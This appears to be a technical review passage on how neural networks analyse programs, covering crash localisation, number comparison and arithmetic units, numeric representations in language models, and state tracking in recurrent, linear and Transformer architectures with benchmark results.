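Without descriptions, the instruction-pointer network assigned the highest probability to the right line for 50.8 percent of the crashing programs. For comparison, Bieber and colleagues trained Transformers that made a prediction for each line and combined these into one overall prediction. The better of them identified the right line for 48.2 percent. With descriptions, the instruction-pointer network reached 64.7 percent, or 68.8 percent when it had access to the description at every step, while the Transformers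 stayed below 49 percent.

This is good evidence that the pointer carries information about where programs fail. It isn't evidence that the pointer moves as an interpreter's would. One of the printed examples is close to a buffer overrun:

```
res = 0
for i in range(1, len(A)+1, 2):
    res += A[i] % 2
```

The loop visits every second position of the list A, but its upper limit is one too high. If A has an odd number of elements, the last index lies just past the end. The network correctly predicted an index error, with 69 percent confidence. But when locating the error, it assigned most of the probability to "res = 0", a line that can't fail, and only 0.1 percent to the line that reads A[i]. In another example, the program tries to read more lines of input than there are. The network assigned nearly all the probability to the right kind of error, but placed it one line too late.

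### How much of the flow the networks receive

A natural objection is that these networks are given the program flow they are credited with following. A parser or compiler builds the graph, and the network only follows its edges.

For the compiler analyses, the objection is largely right. Cummins and colleagues point out that to learn reachability, a graph network only has to pass a message unchanged along control edges. A simpler graph network in their comparison, whose only information about each instruction was its operation, such as "add" or "store", scored 99.8 percent on reachability and 99.9 percent on dominance. It scored 0.9 percent on common subexpressions, where the answer depends on what the instructions operate on. The data edges provide even more of the answer than the control edges do. LLVM code gives most computed values a new name, so the edge into an instruction already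 leads back to the one place that produced the value, and a network can find data dependencies by following edges backwards.

The objection is weaker for the instruction-pointer network. A control flow graph shows that line 2 or line 3 may follow the condition, but not which one does. The network has to compute v0 and its remainder to choose between them. The standard graph network received the same graph and was right only half as often as the LSTM that read the lines in order without a graph. Knowing the path was also not enough to compute the values, since even the LSTM that followed the true path, with no branches to choose, got about a third of the programs wrong.

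The network's designers fixed the rule by which the pointer moves, so training only had to find out what each line does to the state and which way each branch goes. Without the pointer, accuracy fell from 62.1 to 28.1 percent. These experiments therefore show that a network can calculate with values along a route through a program if it is designed to follow one, but not that it would learn to follow routes from the text of programs.

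*CodeFlow* (Le, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trained a recurrent network on control flow graphs to predict which lines of a program would run, using recordings of real executions as labels. In its opening example, one loop reduces x from 10 to 4, a second adds every whole number from 0 to 99 to x, and a condition then tests the remainder of x divided by 3. To choose the right branch, a reader has to know that x is now 4,954, a number that appears nowhere in the program. The language model GPT-4 chose the wrong branch. Over a whole test set, CodeFlow predicted exactly the right lines for 75.2 percent of the programs, and the newer GPT-4o did so for 68.1 percent. But CodeFlow had been trained on this task, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a graph is necessary.

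A network may also ignore the control flow in its input. *GraphPass* (2026) describes a graph network that chooses optimisation steps for a compiler and matches the reference choice for about 92 percent of programs. Its input includes the control flow graph, but an experiment with the edges showed that most of the gain came from processing each block of code on its own. In that benchmark, the right answer depended only on which family a program belonged to, so the network could choose correctly without learning where the branches led.

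## Comparing numbers

After a network finds the index and the length of the array, it must decide which is larger. Choi and colleagues deliberately made this step hard by giving every whole number its own token with a random starting embedding, so before training, 53 is no closer to 54 than to a semicolon. They could have used a parser to pass the numbers on as quantities, but they wanted a network that learns everything from the data.

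The labels carry information about order. Suppose array lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 100. Indices of 70 and 71 then get different labels only if the array has exactly 71 cells, while indices of 10 and 90 get different labels for 80 of the 100 lengths. So giving 70 and 71 similar embeddings causes few errors, but doing the same for 10 and 90 causes many. Each number also appears fairly often in training. If 10,000 training programs contain at least two numbers each, every number appears about 200 times on average.

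### An order among a hundred tokens

Choi and colleagues plotted the learned embeddings of the numbers from 1 to 100. The closer two numbers were in value, the more similar their embeddings were. The value of one of the 32 embedding dimensions rose steadily as the numbers increased. They also plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. In that plot, the numbers formed a line in increasing order, and the variable names formed a separate group.

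One ordered dimension is enough to compare two numbers. Suppose it stores each number as a hundredth of its value, so that 53 becomes 0.53 and 70 becomes 0.70. A last layer could then calculate the probability that a write is safe like this, using the function σ from the LSTM's gates:

```
P(safe) = σ(1000 × (length − index) − 5)
```

| Length | Index | Inside σ | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.70 | −175 | about 0 |
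| 0.53 | 0.53 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 0.53 | 0.52 | 5 | 0.993 |

The spacing need not be even, as long as the order is right. Mistakes in the order matter most for close numbers. If training had swapped the places of 52 and 53, this formula would wrongly reject a write to cell 52 of an array of 53 cells, but it would still correctly reject a write to cell 70. The published plots show a clear trend, but not whether every neighbouring pair is in order, and Choi and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for close and distant numbers.

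The formula also subtracts the index from the length, whereas the memory network adds up everything it retrieves. The network could separate the index from the length if a second dimension also encoded size. Position encoding weights a number near the end of its line more heavily in some dimensions than in others, so the last layer could combine two such dimensions to give the index and the length opposite signs.

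### Numbers outside the vocabulary

Choi and colleagues wrote that their network learned "the concept of numbers". Sestili and colleagues tested what happens when the numbers are new. Their networks, trained on the s-bAbI programs, knew the numbers from 0 to 99. Adding 1,000 to every number in a program would leave all the verdicts unchanged, since 1,070 exceeds 1,053 just as 70 exceeds 53. But the networks have no embedding for 1,070. To process it at all, someone has to replace it with a token they know, and without further information one choice is as good as another. Sestili and colleagues therefore replaced every number in the test programs with 0 and ran the same ten networks again. The table gives median counts of correct verdicts:

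| Type of write | Original numbers | All numbers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| No branch reasoning needed, unsafe | 18,303 | 2,182 |
| No branch reasoning needed, safe | 18,226 | 16,859 |
| Branch or loop matters, unsafe | 21,466 | 22,604 |
| Branch or loop matters, safe | 11,379 | 2,956 |

After the change, the networks still classified most of the safe writes in the second row correctly, but only because they now called nearly 90 percent of all the simpler writes safe. Their accuracy on all the simpler writes fell from 96 to 50 percent, no better than chance. Where a branch or loop mattered, they usually answered "unsafe", and their accuracy was 67 percent, the same as if they had always given that answer.

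No other method could have recovered the original verdicts either, because the replacement removes the numbers that determine them. The test therefore shows what is lost by using a fixed vocabulary, not how well the networks compare numbers. The original verdicts also don't fit the altered programs, in which an array of 0 cells has no valid index, so every one of the simpler writes is out of bounds.

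A gap inside the familiar range would cause the same problem. If the training programs contained 60 and 62 but never 61, the embedding of 61 would keep its random starting values, and nothing the network had learned about 60 and 62 would help. People can place a number they have never seen, such as 1,061, because they work out its size from its digits. Choi and colleagues' network had learned the order of a hundred symbols, much as someone might learn the alphabet. This is an achievement, since nobody told the network the order, but it isn't a concept of number that extends to new cases.

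### Units that calculate with quantities

Sestili and colleagues suggested giving the network numbers as quantities, for example with the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU). In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) observed that ordinary networks handle quantities badly too. They trained networks only to reproduce a number between −5 and 5. Outside that range, the errors grew quickly, especially in networks built on functions such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs.

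The NALU avoids such functions along the path that the numbers take. It receives a list of numbers x and calculates:

```
W = tanh(Ŵ) * σ(M̂)                weights, pushed towards −1, 0 or 1
a = W x                           addition and subtraction
m = exp(W log(|x| + ε))           multiplication and division
g = σ(G x)                        gate
y = g * a + (1 − g) * m           output
```

Training adjusts Ŵ, M̂ and G. If x contains a length of 53 and an index of 70, weights of 1 and −1 give a = 53 − 70 = −17. The same weights give the same result for 1,053 and 1,070. The third line uses logarithms. Adding logarithms multiplies the original numbers, so weights of 1 and 1 turn 6 and 7 into 42. The tiny constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The gate selects one of the two results.

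Trask and colleagues tested the NALU on small programs with additions, subtractions and if-statements, using an LSTM to set the unit's weights at each step. They trained the networks on numbers of up to two digits and tested them on numbers of three and four digits. Of the networks they compared, only the one with the NALU handled the larger numbers. But that network received each number as a single value, whereas Zaremba and Sutskever's LSTM read numbers digit by digit.

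In another experiment, networks had to convert written numbers such as "seven hundred and two" into quantities after training on 169 examples between 0 and 1,000. On new numbers, an LSTM was off by 29.4 on average, and an LSTM followed by a NALU was off by 0.41. The network with the NALU could also interpret "eighty" on its own, though it had seen the word only in combinations such as "eighty one". So a network can learn to build a quantity from tokens, if each token represents part of a number rather than all of it.

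### What later tests found

The NALU proved hard to train. Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, repeated one of the original tasks, in which a network has to add up two groups of numbers and then combine the two sums. They trained on numbers from 1 to 2, tested on numbers from 2 to 6, and counted a run as successful only if its error was close to that of a nearly perfect solution. These are the percentages of successful runs out of 100:

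| Unit | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| The NALU's separate parts, without the gate | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| Madsen and Johansen's own units | 100 | 100 | 98 |

The gate caused much of the problem. Both parts learned early in training, and the gate then came to select one almost at random. If it selected the wrong part, the other stopped receiving an error signal, so training could not correct the selection.

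Trask and colleagues had reported errors near zero on this kind of task. Part of the difference may come from their metric, which expressed each error as a percentage of an untrained network's error. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, point out that almost anything looks good by that standard. Schlör, Ring and Hotho (2020), in *iNALU*, also found training unstable in deeper networks, and noted that the NALU cannot multiply or divide negative numbers properly. The unit discards the sign because its logarithm needs a positive input.

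Mistry and colleagues then tested the NALU and its successors on single operations with two inputs, over nine ranges of training numbers. No unit learned division in every range, and the NALU didn't learn it in any. Madsen and Johansen's addition unit succeeded in all nine ranges, but it failed in two of them when the input also contained eight irrelevant numbers, which is a worrying result for programs with dummy variables.

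Detecting an overrun mostly requires subtraction, the easier part, but it also requires a yes or no at the end. Faber and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Neural Status Registers*, built a unit for this step. They copied the way a processor compares two numbers, which is to subtract one from the other and record whether the difference is positive and whether it is zero. Their unit uses smooth versions of these two signals, so that ordinary training can adjust it:

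```
d  = first number − second number
B₊ = tanh(λ d)                    is d positive?
B₀ = 1 − 2 tanh(λ d)²             is d zero?
y  = σ(w₊ B₊ + w₀ B₀ + b)         probability that the comparison holds
```

To test whether a length is greater than an index, the unit could learn w₊ = 20, w₀ = 0 and b = −10, with λ fixed at 1. A difference of 1 then gives a probability of 0.995, and a difference of 0 gives practically zero. Larger differences give probabilities even closer to 1, and because tanh flattens out, they all give nearly the same result, so the size of the numbers doesn't matter.

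Faber and Wattenhofer trained the unit on whole numbers from −10 to 9 and tested it on pairs at most five apart. It ordered the pairs correctly even when the numbers were around 10 trillion. An ordinary network with the same number of weights was right about 70 percent of the time for numbers around 10,000 and no better than chance around 100,000. The new unit was slightly less reliable at recognising equal numbers, with 93 percent accuracy. Its designers also had to choose λ to suit the smallest difference that matters.

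These units need numeric values as input, but "70" in source code is text, so a parser or another part of the network has to convert it first. Sestili and colleagues left it to future work to combine such a unit with their memory network.

### Numbers in language models

Language models avoid the vocabulary problem by building numbers from smaller tokens. Some, such as Llama 2, split numbers into single digits, while others, such as GPT-4, use tokens of up to three digits. Any whole number can then be built from known tokens, but its size depends on all of those tokens and their order. GPT-4's tokeniser keeps 999 whole and splits 1000 into "100" and "0", so comparing only the first tokens would wrongly rank 999 above 1000.

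Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained probes to predict a number's logarithm from the internal activity of seven models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, a weighted sum of the activity at one layer recovered numbers in artificial test questions with a typical error of 2.3 percent, and numbers in scientific papers with an error of 19 percent. The models therefore represent size far beyond a list of a hundred tokens, though on a scale that makes neighbouring large numbers hard to tell apart. When two numbers were within about 15 percent of each other, the probes' estimates ordered them no better than chance.

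The models must do more than compare two such estimates, because they answered questions like "Which is larger, 570 or 580?" without error. When the notation differed, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580, the seven models were right in only 50 to 70 percent of cases, and two of them almost always named the second number. Yet a probe that read their activity at the end of the question identified the larger number in 94 to 99 percent of cases, so the models had the information but mostly didn't use it in their answers. OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 answered 94 percent correctly. Training on the task raised the small models' average from 57 to 92 percent, so the failure isn't a fixed limit of the architecture.

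Close numbers can be hard to compare even when they are written in the same notation. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model had to pick the larger of two three-digit numbers after seeing 8,192 examples. It was right 97 percent of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68 percent when they differed by a fifteenth. Psychologists have found that people also have more difficulty comparing digits that are close in value.

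### Separate cues instead of a conversion

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, looked at how models reach such a verdict. They asked seven models which of two quantities is larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. The correct answer depends on the sign of this sum, where r is the numeral and s the size of its unit:

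```
log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂
```

To decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, a model could convert both to one unit and compare them. Or it could weigh two separate cues, that 110 is the larger numeral and that the metre is the larger unit. These cues disagree, so the model's answer would depend on which it gave more weight. The base-10 logarithm of the ratio of 110 cm to 1.2 m is about −0.04, with the numerals contributing 1.96 and the units −2, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

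To find out which account fits, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other and tried to predict this preference from different information. The table shows the share of the variation that each predictor explained for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller:

| Predictor | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
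|---|---|---|
| True difference in size | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Rough size of each quantity in a common unit | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Which numeral is larger, which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The true difference can't vary much among close comparisons, so it was bound to explain less there. But a model that converted the units correctly would still change its preference when the longer quantity changed sides. This model's preference followed the two cues instead, and its accuracy dropped sharply where they nearly cancelled. These correlations don't establish a cause, so Sasaki and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity. Changes along the directions that represent the two cues shifted the answers more effectively than changes based on the other explanations.

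Addition seems to work in a similar way. Sasaki and colleagues relate their result to that of Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models do arithmetic by combining many partial rules. These rules respond to the range of the inputs, to remainders or to the range of the result. For example, for 47 + 25, one rule might favour results in the seventies and another results that end in 2. Neither rule performs the addition, but together they give 72.

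These models are much smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The mechanism is still relevant to buffer overruns, because C programs also express sizes in different units. An array of 12 integers usually occupies 48 bytes, so copying 40 bytes into it is safe even though 40 is greater than 12, but copying 49 bytes overruns it. A model that weighed the numerals and the units separately would be most likely to fail when the two sizes almost match, as in an off-by-one error.

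## Keeping a value current as it is overwritten

Comparing an index with an array's length only helps if both numbers are current. In Choi and colleagues' level 4 programs, a length variable changes once, for example from 31 to 48, and a network that retrieves the 31 may give the wrong answer even if it compares numbers perfectly. Other programs have updates that are harder to follow, such as a loop that adds one to an index many times or a sorting routine that keeps exchanging the elements of a list. Researchers use the term state tracking for the general problem of working out the state that a sequence of updates leads to.

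### Four kinds of update

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, published in November 2026, sorts updates into four levels of difficulty:

```
let x = 4      constant: x keeps this value for good
x = 2          reassignment: the line states the new value
x = x + 3      self-reference: the new value depends on the old one
x, y = y, x    swap: each variable takes the other's value
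```

The technical names of these levels are r-trivial, aperiodic, soluble and general finite. Programs at the harder levels can also contain the easier kinds of update.

To find a constant's value, a reader only needs the line that sets it. If a variable is reassigned several times, only the last reassignment matters. With self-reference, as in x = x + 1, every update since the last reassignment matters, but if the updates are all additions, a reader can add them up in any order. With swaps, the order matters too. Suppose a, b and c hold 1, 2 and 3. Swapping a with b and then b with c gives 2, 3, 1, while the same two swaps in the opposite order give 3, 1, 2.

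The theory covers variables with a limited number of possible values, where addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, as it does for unsigned integers in C. In the smallest case, a variable has two possible values and every update flips it from one to the other. To track the value, a network has to determine whether the number of flips so far is odd or even, a problem called parity.

The four levels follow from a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which shows that a chain of simple parts can imitate any system with finitely many states. Constants need only latches, which stay set once they are set. Reassignment needs flip-flops, which hold the most recent value, and self-reference also needs counters that wrap around. These parts are enough for swaps among up to four variables, but swaps among five or more need another kind of part that no combination of flip-flops and counters can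 replace.

### Recurrent networks as automata and counters

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next token. The light switch is an automaton with two states. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) recounts work from the 1990s establishing that recurrent networks can imitate finite automata. All four levels describe systems with finitely many states, so a recurrent network with suitable weights can handle them all at any length.

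Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1992 that recurrent networks can simulate any computer, but their proof requires infinitely precise numbers. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) reports that one such construction stores a stack of bits in a single number, and that 32-bit precision runs out after roughly 15 bits.

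Weiss and colleagues therefore asked what recurrent networks can do with limited precision and one step per token. They found that the LSTM can count in a way that its simpler relative, the GRU, cannot. If an LSTM's forget gate and input gate are both 1, the cell adds new content to its old value, so new content of 1 or −1 makes it count up or down. Counting up performs "x = x + 1" without wrapping around. A GRU's state is always a weighted average of the old state and new content between −1 and 1, so it cannot keep growing.

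They also trained small networks to recognise strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The training strings had up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM was reliable up to 256 of each, and its internal activity showed a cell counting up and then down. Beyond that, it began to accept strings with one b too many. Its gates came close to 1 but didn't reach it, so the count slowly drifted, as it would in a cell that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b. The GRU made the same mistake from 39 a's on, well within the training range.

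Buffer overruns are harder to detect because an LSTM passes its cells' contents on through tanh, which works well for checking whether a count is zero but not for comparing two large counts. For example, tanh(53) and tanh(70) agree to more than 40 decimal places. To compare such counts, the network would have to store them on a smaller scale or use one cell to count the difference.

### The price of fast training

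A recurrent network has to process text one token at a time, which makes training slow. A Transformer processes all tokens at once in a fixed number of layers, so it has to track a chain of 1,000 swaps with the same number of layers as a chain of ten.

Complexity theory can make this limit precise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve for inputs of any length, using gates that can count their inputs. NC¹ uses simpler gates but allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. NC¹ contains all of TC⁰, and tracking swaps among five variables is one of its hardest problems. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, TC⁰'s fixed-depth circuits cannot track these swaps at every length.

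Merrill and Sabharwal had placed Transformers within TC⁰ in 2023. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved the same for S4 and Mamba, two linear recurrent networks. Their proof lets the numbers inside the network become more precise for longer inputs, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the length. The result was surprising because S4 and Mamba, unlike Transformers, have a state that they update at every token:

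```
new state = A × old state + b
```

Here A is a matrix, and A and b don't depend on the old state, so training can be fast: a computer can multiply the matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. For 64,000 tokens, this takes 16 rounds instead of 64,000 steps. A non-linear function such as tanh between the updates would prevent this grouping. *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017) had promoted linear recurrence for this reason, pointing to results in which linear networks roughly matched the accuracy of non-linear ones in a fraction of the training time.

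But S4 uses the same matrix A for every token. In Mamba, A is diagonal, so each number in the state gets its own multiplier. A number can persist or fade, but it cannot move to another place in the state, and a swap requires such a move.

Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on three tasks, each with 60 possible updates, and recorded how many layers each network needed to reach 90 percent accuracy. A standard recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested. On the two tasks where the order of the updates matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. One of those two tasks lies within TC⁰, so the limits of TC⁰ cannot fully explain the result. Either these networks can express only part of TC⁰, or training fails to find a solution that exists.

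Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that non-linear recurrent networks can solve problems that no linear one can, under similar unproved assumptions about complexity classes. The extra power also makes them harder to run in parallel. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, a Transformer needs a depth of roughly 16 to 20 steps and a linear network about three times as many, while a non-linear network probably needs 256 to 400. In the paper's experiments, only non-linear networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected.

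### How DeltaNet swaps two variables

DeltaNet is a linear recurrent network whose matrix can move values around. Its update is:

```
S_t = (I − β k kᵀ) S_{t−1} + β k vᵀ
```

S is the state, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The key k is a unit vector that selects part of the state, v is the new content, and β is the strength of the update. The network computes k, v and β from the current token.

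Suppose the state holds two variables, x = 3 and y = 5. For the reassignment "x = 9", the network can use k = (1, 0), β = 1 and v = 9. The first part of the formula then erases the 3, and the second writes the 9.

For a swap, nothing new has to enter, so v is zero. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix becomes:

```
k kᵀ       = ½ × [  1  −1 ]
                 [ −1   1 ]

I − 2 k kᵀ =     [  0   1 ]
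                 [  1   0 ]
```

The top row makes the new x equal to the old y, and the bottom row makes the new y equal to the old x. With the same key, other strengths have these effects:

| β | New x | New y | y − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |

The sum of the two variables is always 8, and the update multiplies their difference by 1 − β. This factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix, the amount by which it stretches, shrinks or flips the state along the one direction it changes. The original DeltaNet keeps β at or below 1, so the factor is never negative. Its update can bring x and y closer together, or make them equal and lose both values, but it cannot exchange them.

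*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) uses the light switch to prove that other keys or more layers don't remove this limit. Each flip applies the same matrix to the state. If none of the matrix's eigenvalues is negative or complex, every number in the state eventually settles down or keeps growing in one direction. Because a computer stores numbers with limited range and precision, the stored state eventually stops changing, and the output can no longer alternate between "on" and "off". Later layers then receive a constant input, so their states eventually stop changing too.

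They fixed this by doubling β, which requires no additional computation. They trained networks on up to 40 flips and tested them on up to 256. The best of three DeltaNet runs was hardly better than guessing without the doubling and perfect with it. A corresponding change to Mamba had the same effect.

They also tested swaps among five objects. One layer of the extended DeltaNet learned the task fully, while five layers of the original worked only slightly beyond the training length. Results got worse when a single token could rearrange more than two objects, since one update can perform only one swap. Rearranging five objects takes up to four swaps, and when a single token could stand for any rearrangement of the five, no network got whole sequences right, even at the training length. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens let the five-layer network handle about 50 rearrangements.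 Source code already spreads rearrangements over many tokens, as in the line "a, b, c = c, a, b".

### What rounding changes

The proof about β contains a simplification. Grazzi and colleagues multiplied the matrices exactly and rounded only the results, whereas a computer rounds during the calculation. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives an example in which this reverses the conclusion. The key is (−0.8, 0.6) and β is 1, so the matrix is:

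```
[ 0.36  0.48 ]
[ 0.48  0.64 ]
```

Start with the state (0.12, 0.15) and round every product to two decimals:

```
first number:   0.36 × 0.12 + 0.48 × 0.15  →  0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11
second number:  0.48 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.15  →  0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16
```

The new state is (0.11, 0.16). Applying the matrix again, with the same rounding, gives (0.12, 0.15), so the state alternates between these two values forever and can represent the light switch. In exact arithmetic, the first update would give (0.1152, 0.1536), and later updates would leave it unchanged.

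So, strictly speaking, DeltaNet with β up to 1 can track parity. But the example depends on a particular way of rounding and on states that differ by only 0.01. Although it shows that suitable weights exist, it doesn't show that training would find them.

### Which networks can express which updates

The summary below covers these results and others that the same paper proves or collects. Gated DeltaNet is a variant of DeltaNet that can also fade its whole state. "Fixed precision" means the number of bits doesn't depend on the input's length, and "growing precision" means it increases with the logarithm of the length.

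| Network | What it can express at any length | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear recurrent network | All four levels | Fixed precision |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | All four levels | Fixed precision, and a fixed text before the input |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Constants, reassignment, some self-reference | Fixed precision; the self-reference depends on rounding |
| Idealised Transformer | Constants, reassignment, self-reference | Growing precision; no swaps if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
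| Standard Transformer | Constants and some reassignment | Fixed precision, except in the sums that attention computes |
| Standard Transformer | Constants | Fixed precision throughout |

In the last row, some ways of rounding also allow some reassignment. "No swaps" refers to swaps among five or more variables.

The idealised Transformer attends only to the best-matching tokens and averages them if there is a tie. To find the latest assignment to x, it can match all assignments to x and use their positions to break the tie. When x is updated from its own previous value, the model can count how many lines add 1, how many add 2 and so on, then calculate the remainder at the end, without following each update in turn. Both methods need numbers that become more precise as the text gets longer, since a fixed number of bits cannot distinguish arbitrarily many positions. Nobody yet knows exactly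 what a standard Transformer can express with growing precision.

The hierarchy leaves out CNNs. A stack of convolutional layers without pooling has a fixed reach, so it misses even a constant that is far enough away. With max-pooling over the whole text, it can detect a constant anywhere. But it cannot determine which of two distant assignments to x came last if the lines around both are the same, just as the shallow CNN could not distinguish the two malloc programs.

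### Learning to track variables from Python sessions

Most of these training experiments gave the network the correct state after every update. A language model trained on code gets no such labels, and it can predict most tokens without tracking any variable's value.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, tested whether networks can learn state tracking under these conditions. They wrote rearrangements as Python sessions with occasional print commands. With three variables, a session might look like this:

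```
>>> a, b, c = 3, 5, 8
>>> a, b = b, a
>>> b, c = c, b
>>> print(b)
8
```

To predict the 8, a network has to work out what b holds after both swaps. Each print reveals only part of the state, because a network given all the variables at once could ignore everything before that print.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained Transformer, was trained further on sessions with 64 commands and five variables. When the commands were simple swaps, accuracy fell quickly as prints went from one after every command to one after every four. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model didn't learn the task.

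They then trained three networks of about 280 million parameters from scratch on full rearrangements of five variables: a Transformer, the original DeltaNet and DeltaNet with β up to 2. The sessions grew from 8 commands with a print after each to 64 commands with a print after every eight. In a test with 128 commands and a print after every 16, only the DeltaNet with β up to 2 tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs. The two versions of DeltaNet differ only in the range of β, which makes the comparison between them especially informative.

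The researchers also found the part of the network that does the tracking. The extended DeltaNet has 18 layers with eight heads each, and every head has its own state and β. Only one of the 144 heads, the third in layer 12, consistently set β to 2. Its keys also varied in far fewer directions than those of any other head. When the researchers gradually reduced its β to the original range, the network's predictions became much less accurate. Doing the same to any other head in that layer made no difference. This is stronger evidence than the attention weights that Choi and colleagues printed for their memory network, because it shows how changing the mechanism affects the output.

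### Branches that the network cannot see

In these sessions, the network sees every command that changes the state. Real programs also branch on random numbers, user input or files, which the text doesn't contain:

```
if random() < 0.5:
    b, c = c, b
print(b)
```

After the branch, a network has to keep both possibilities, each with probability one half. If the program then prints b's old value, the swap didn't happen, so c certainly still holds its old value.

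Siems and colleagues show that a linear network has trouble drawing this last conclusion. Suppose its state stores a probability for each combination of variable and value. The branch reduces the entry for "c holds its old value" from 1 to 0.5. The print lets the network set b's entry back to 1 and delete the entries that contradict it, but c's entry stays at 0.5. To restore it to 1, the network would have to divide by the total remaining probability, which isn't linear because that total depends on the state. If the branch and the print repeat with the same outcome, c's entry falls to 0.25, then 0.125, and after about 150 rounds it is too small for a 32-bit number to represent.

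A non-linear recurrent network avoids this problem because it can rescale its state after every step. A linear network can also recover if the program occasionally prints c directly. The argument covers two natural ways of storing the probabilities and doesn't rule out others. With finite precision, there are only finitely many sets of probabilities, so a large enough linear network could in principle have a separate state for each one. For ten variables and ten levels of probability, this would take about 10⁸¹ states. The paper reports no experiments comparing linear and non-linear networks on such programs, so the advantage of non-linear recurrence here is theoretical.

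A fault detector only needs to record which states are still possible, not their exact probabilities. But combining these records across branches isn't linear either, because a state is marked possible whether one branch or two can reach it.

### StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also introduces StateBench, a set of generated problems at all four levels. The generator starts with a program that mixes reassignments and swaps. It writes each swap as three copies, using a temporary variable:

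```
TMP <- a
a <- c
c <- TMP
```

It then derives the easier versions from this program. For the self-reference level, it replaces each copy with an addition that gives the same value. For the reassignment level, it assigns the value directly, and for the constant level, it makes every assignment repeat the variable's initial value. The four versions have the same number of variables, with updates in the same places, so differences in accuracy come from the kind of update.

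One limitation is that only the top-level problems with 8 or 16 variables are hard in the sense that the theory describes. The others have 2 or 4 variables, and swaps among up to four variables formally belong to the self-reference level.

The researchers trained networks of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000 updates. Some of the networks were hybrids that combine attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers.

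| Network | Constants and reassignment | Self-reference | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Learned, but fails on much longer sequences | Fails on longer sequences | Not fully learned even at training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Perfect on longer sequences | Perfect on longer sequences | Learned, but fails just beyond training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Perfect on longer sequences | Perfect on longer sequences | Works up to about 10 times the training length |
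| Hybrids | Nearly perfect on longer sequences | Nearly perfect on longer sequences | Similar to the Gated DeltaNet they contain |

The Transformers' performance on longer sequences depended on how they encoded positions. A version with rotary position embeddings, which rotate each token's query and key by an angle that depends on its position, worked on sequences up to roughly ten times the training length. A version without any position encoding got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training length.

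The results mostly agree with the theory, but there are exceptions in both directions. A Transformer can express constants at any length, but the trained ones failed at this level on long sequences. Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can express swaps at any length, but training produced a solution that broke down after about 2,500 updates. With β up to 1, the network did better on self-reference than the proofs guarantee. The rounding example shows that this is possible, but nobody has shown that the trained networks rely on rounding. StateBench's experiments didn't include an LSTM or any other non-linear recurrent network.

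Pretrained models did worse than networks trained directly on the task. The 7-billion-parameter Transformer Olmo 3 and a hybrid of the same size did well on constants and reached about 90 percent on reassignment, but on swaps they did no better than guessing among five answers, at every length. The same problem was much easier when it described "magic numbers" hidden in an essay, a familiar format for testing long-text recall, than when it described cells in a spreadsheet.

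The researchers also tested four commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had to write out the final state instead of choosing an answer. All four did well on constants and reassignment. On self-reference and swaps, their accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, and was close to zero at somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Inputs of that length contain a few hundred to a few thousand updates, far more than Choi and colleagues' 16-line programs.

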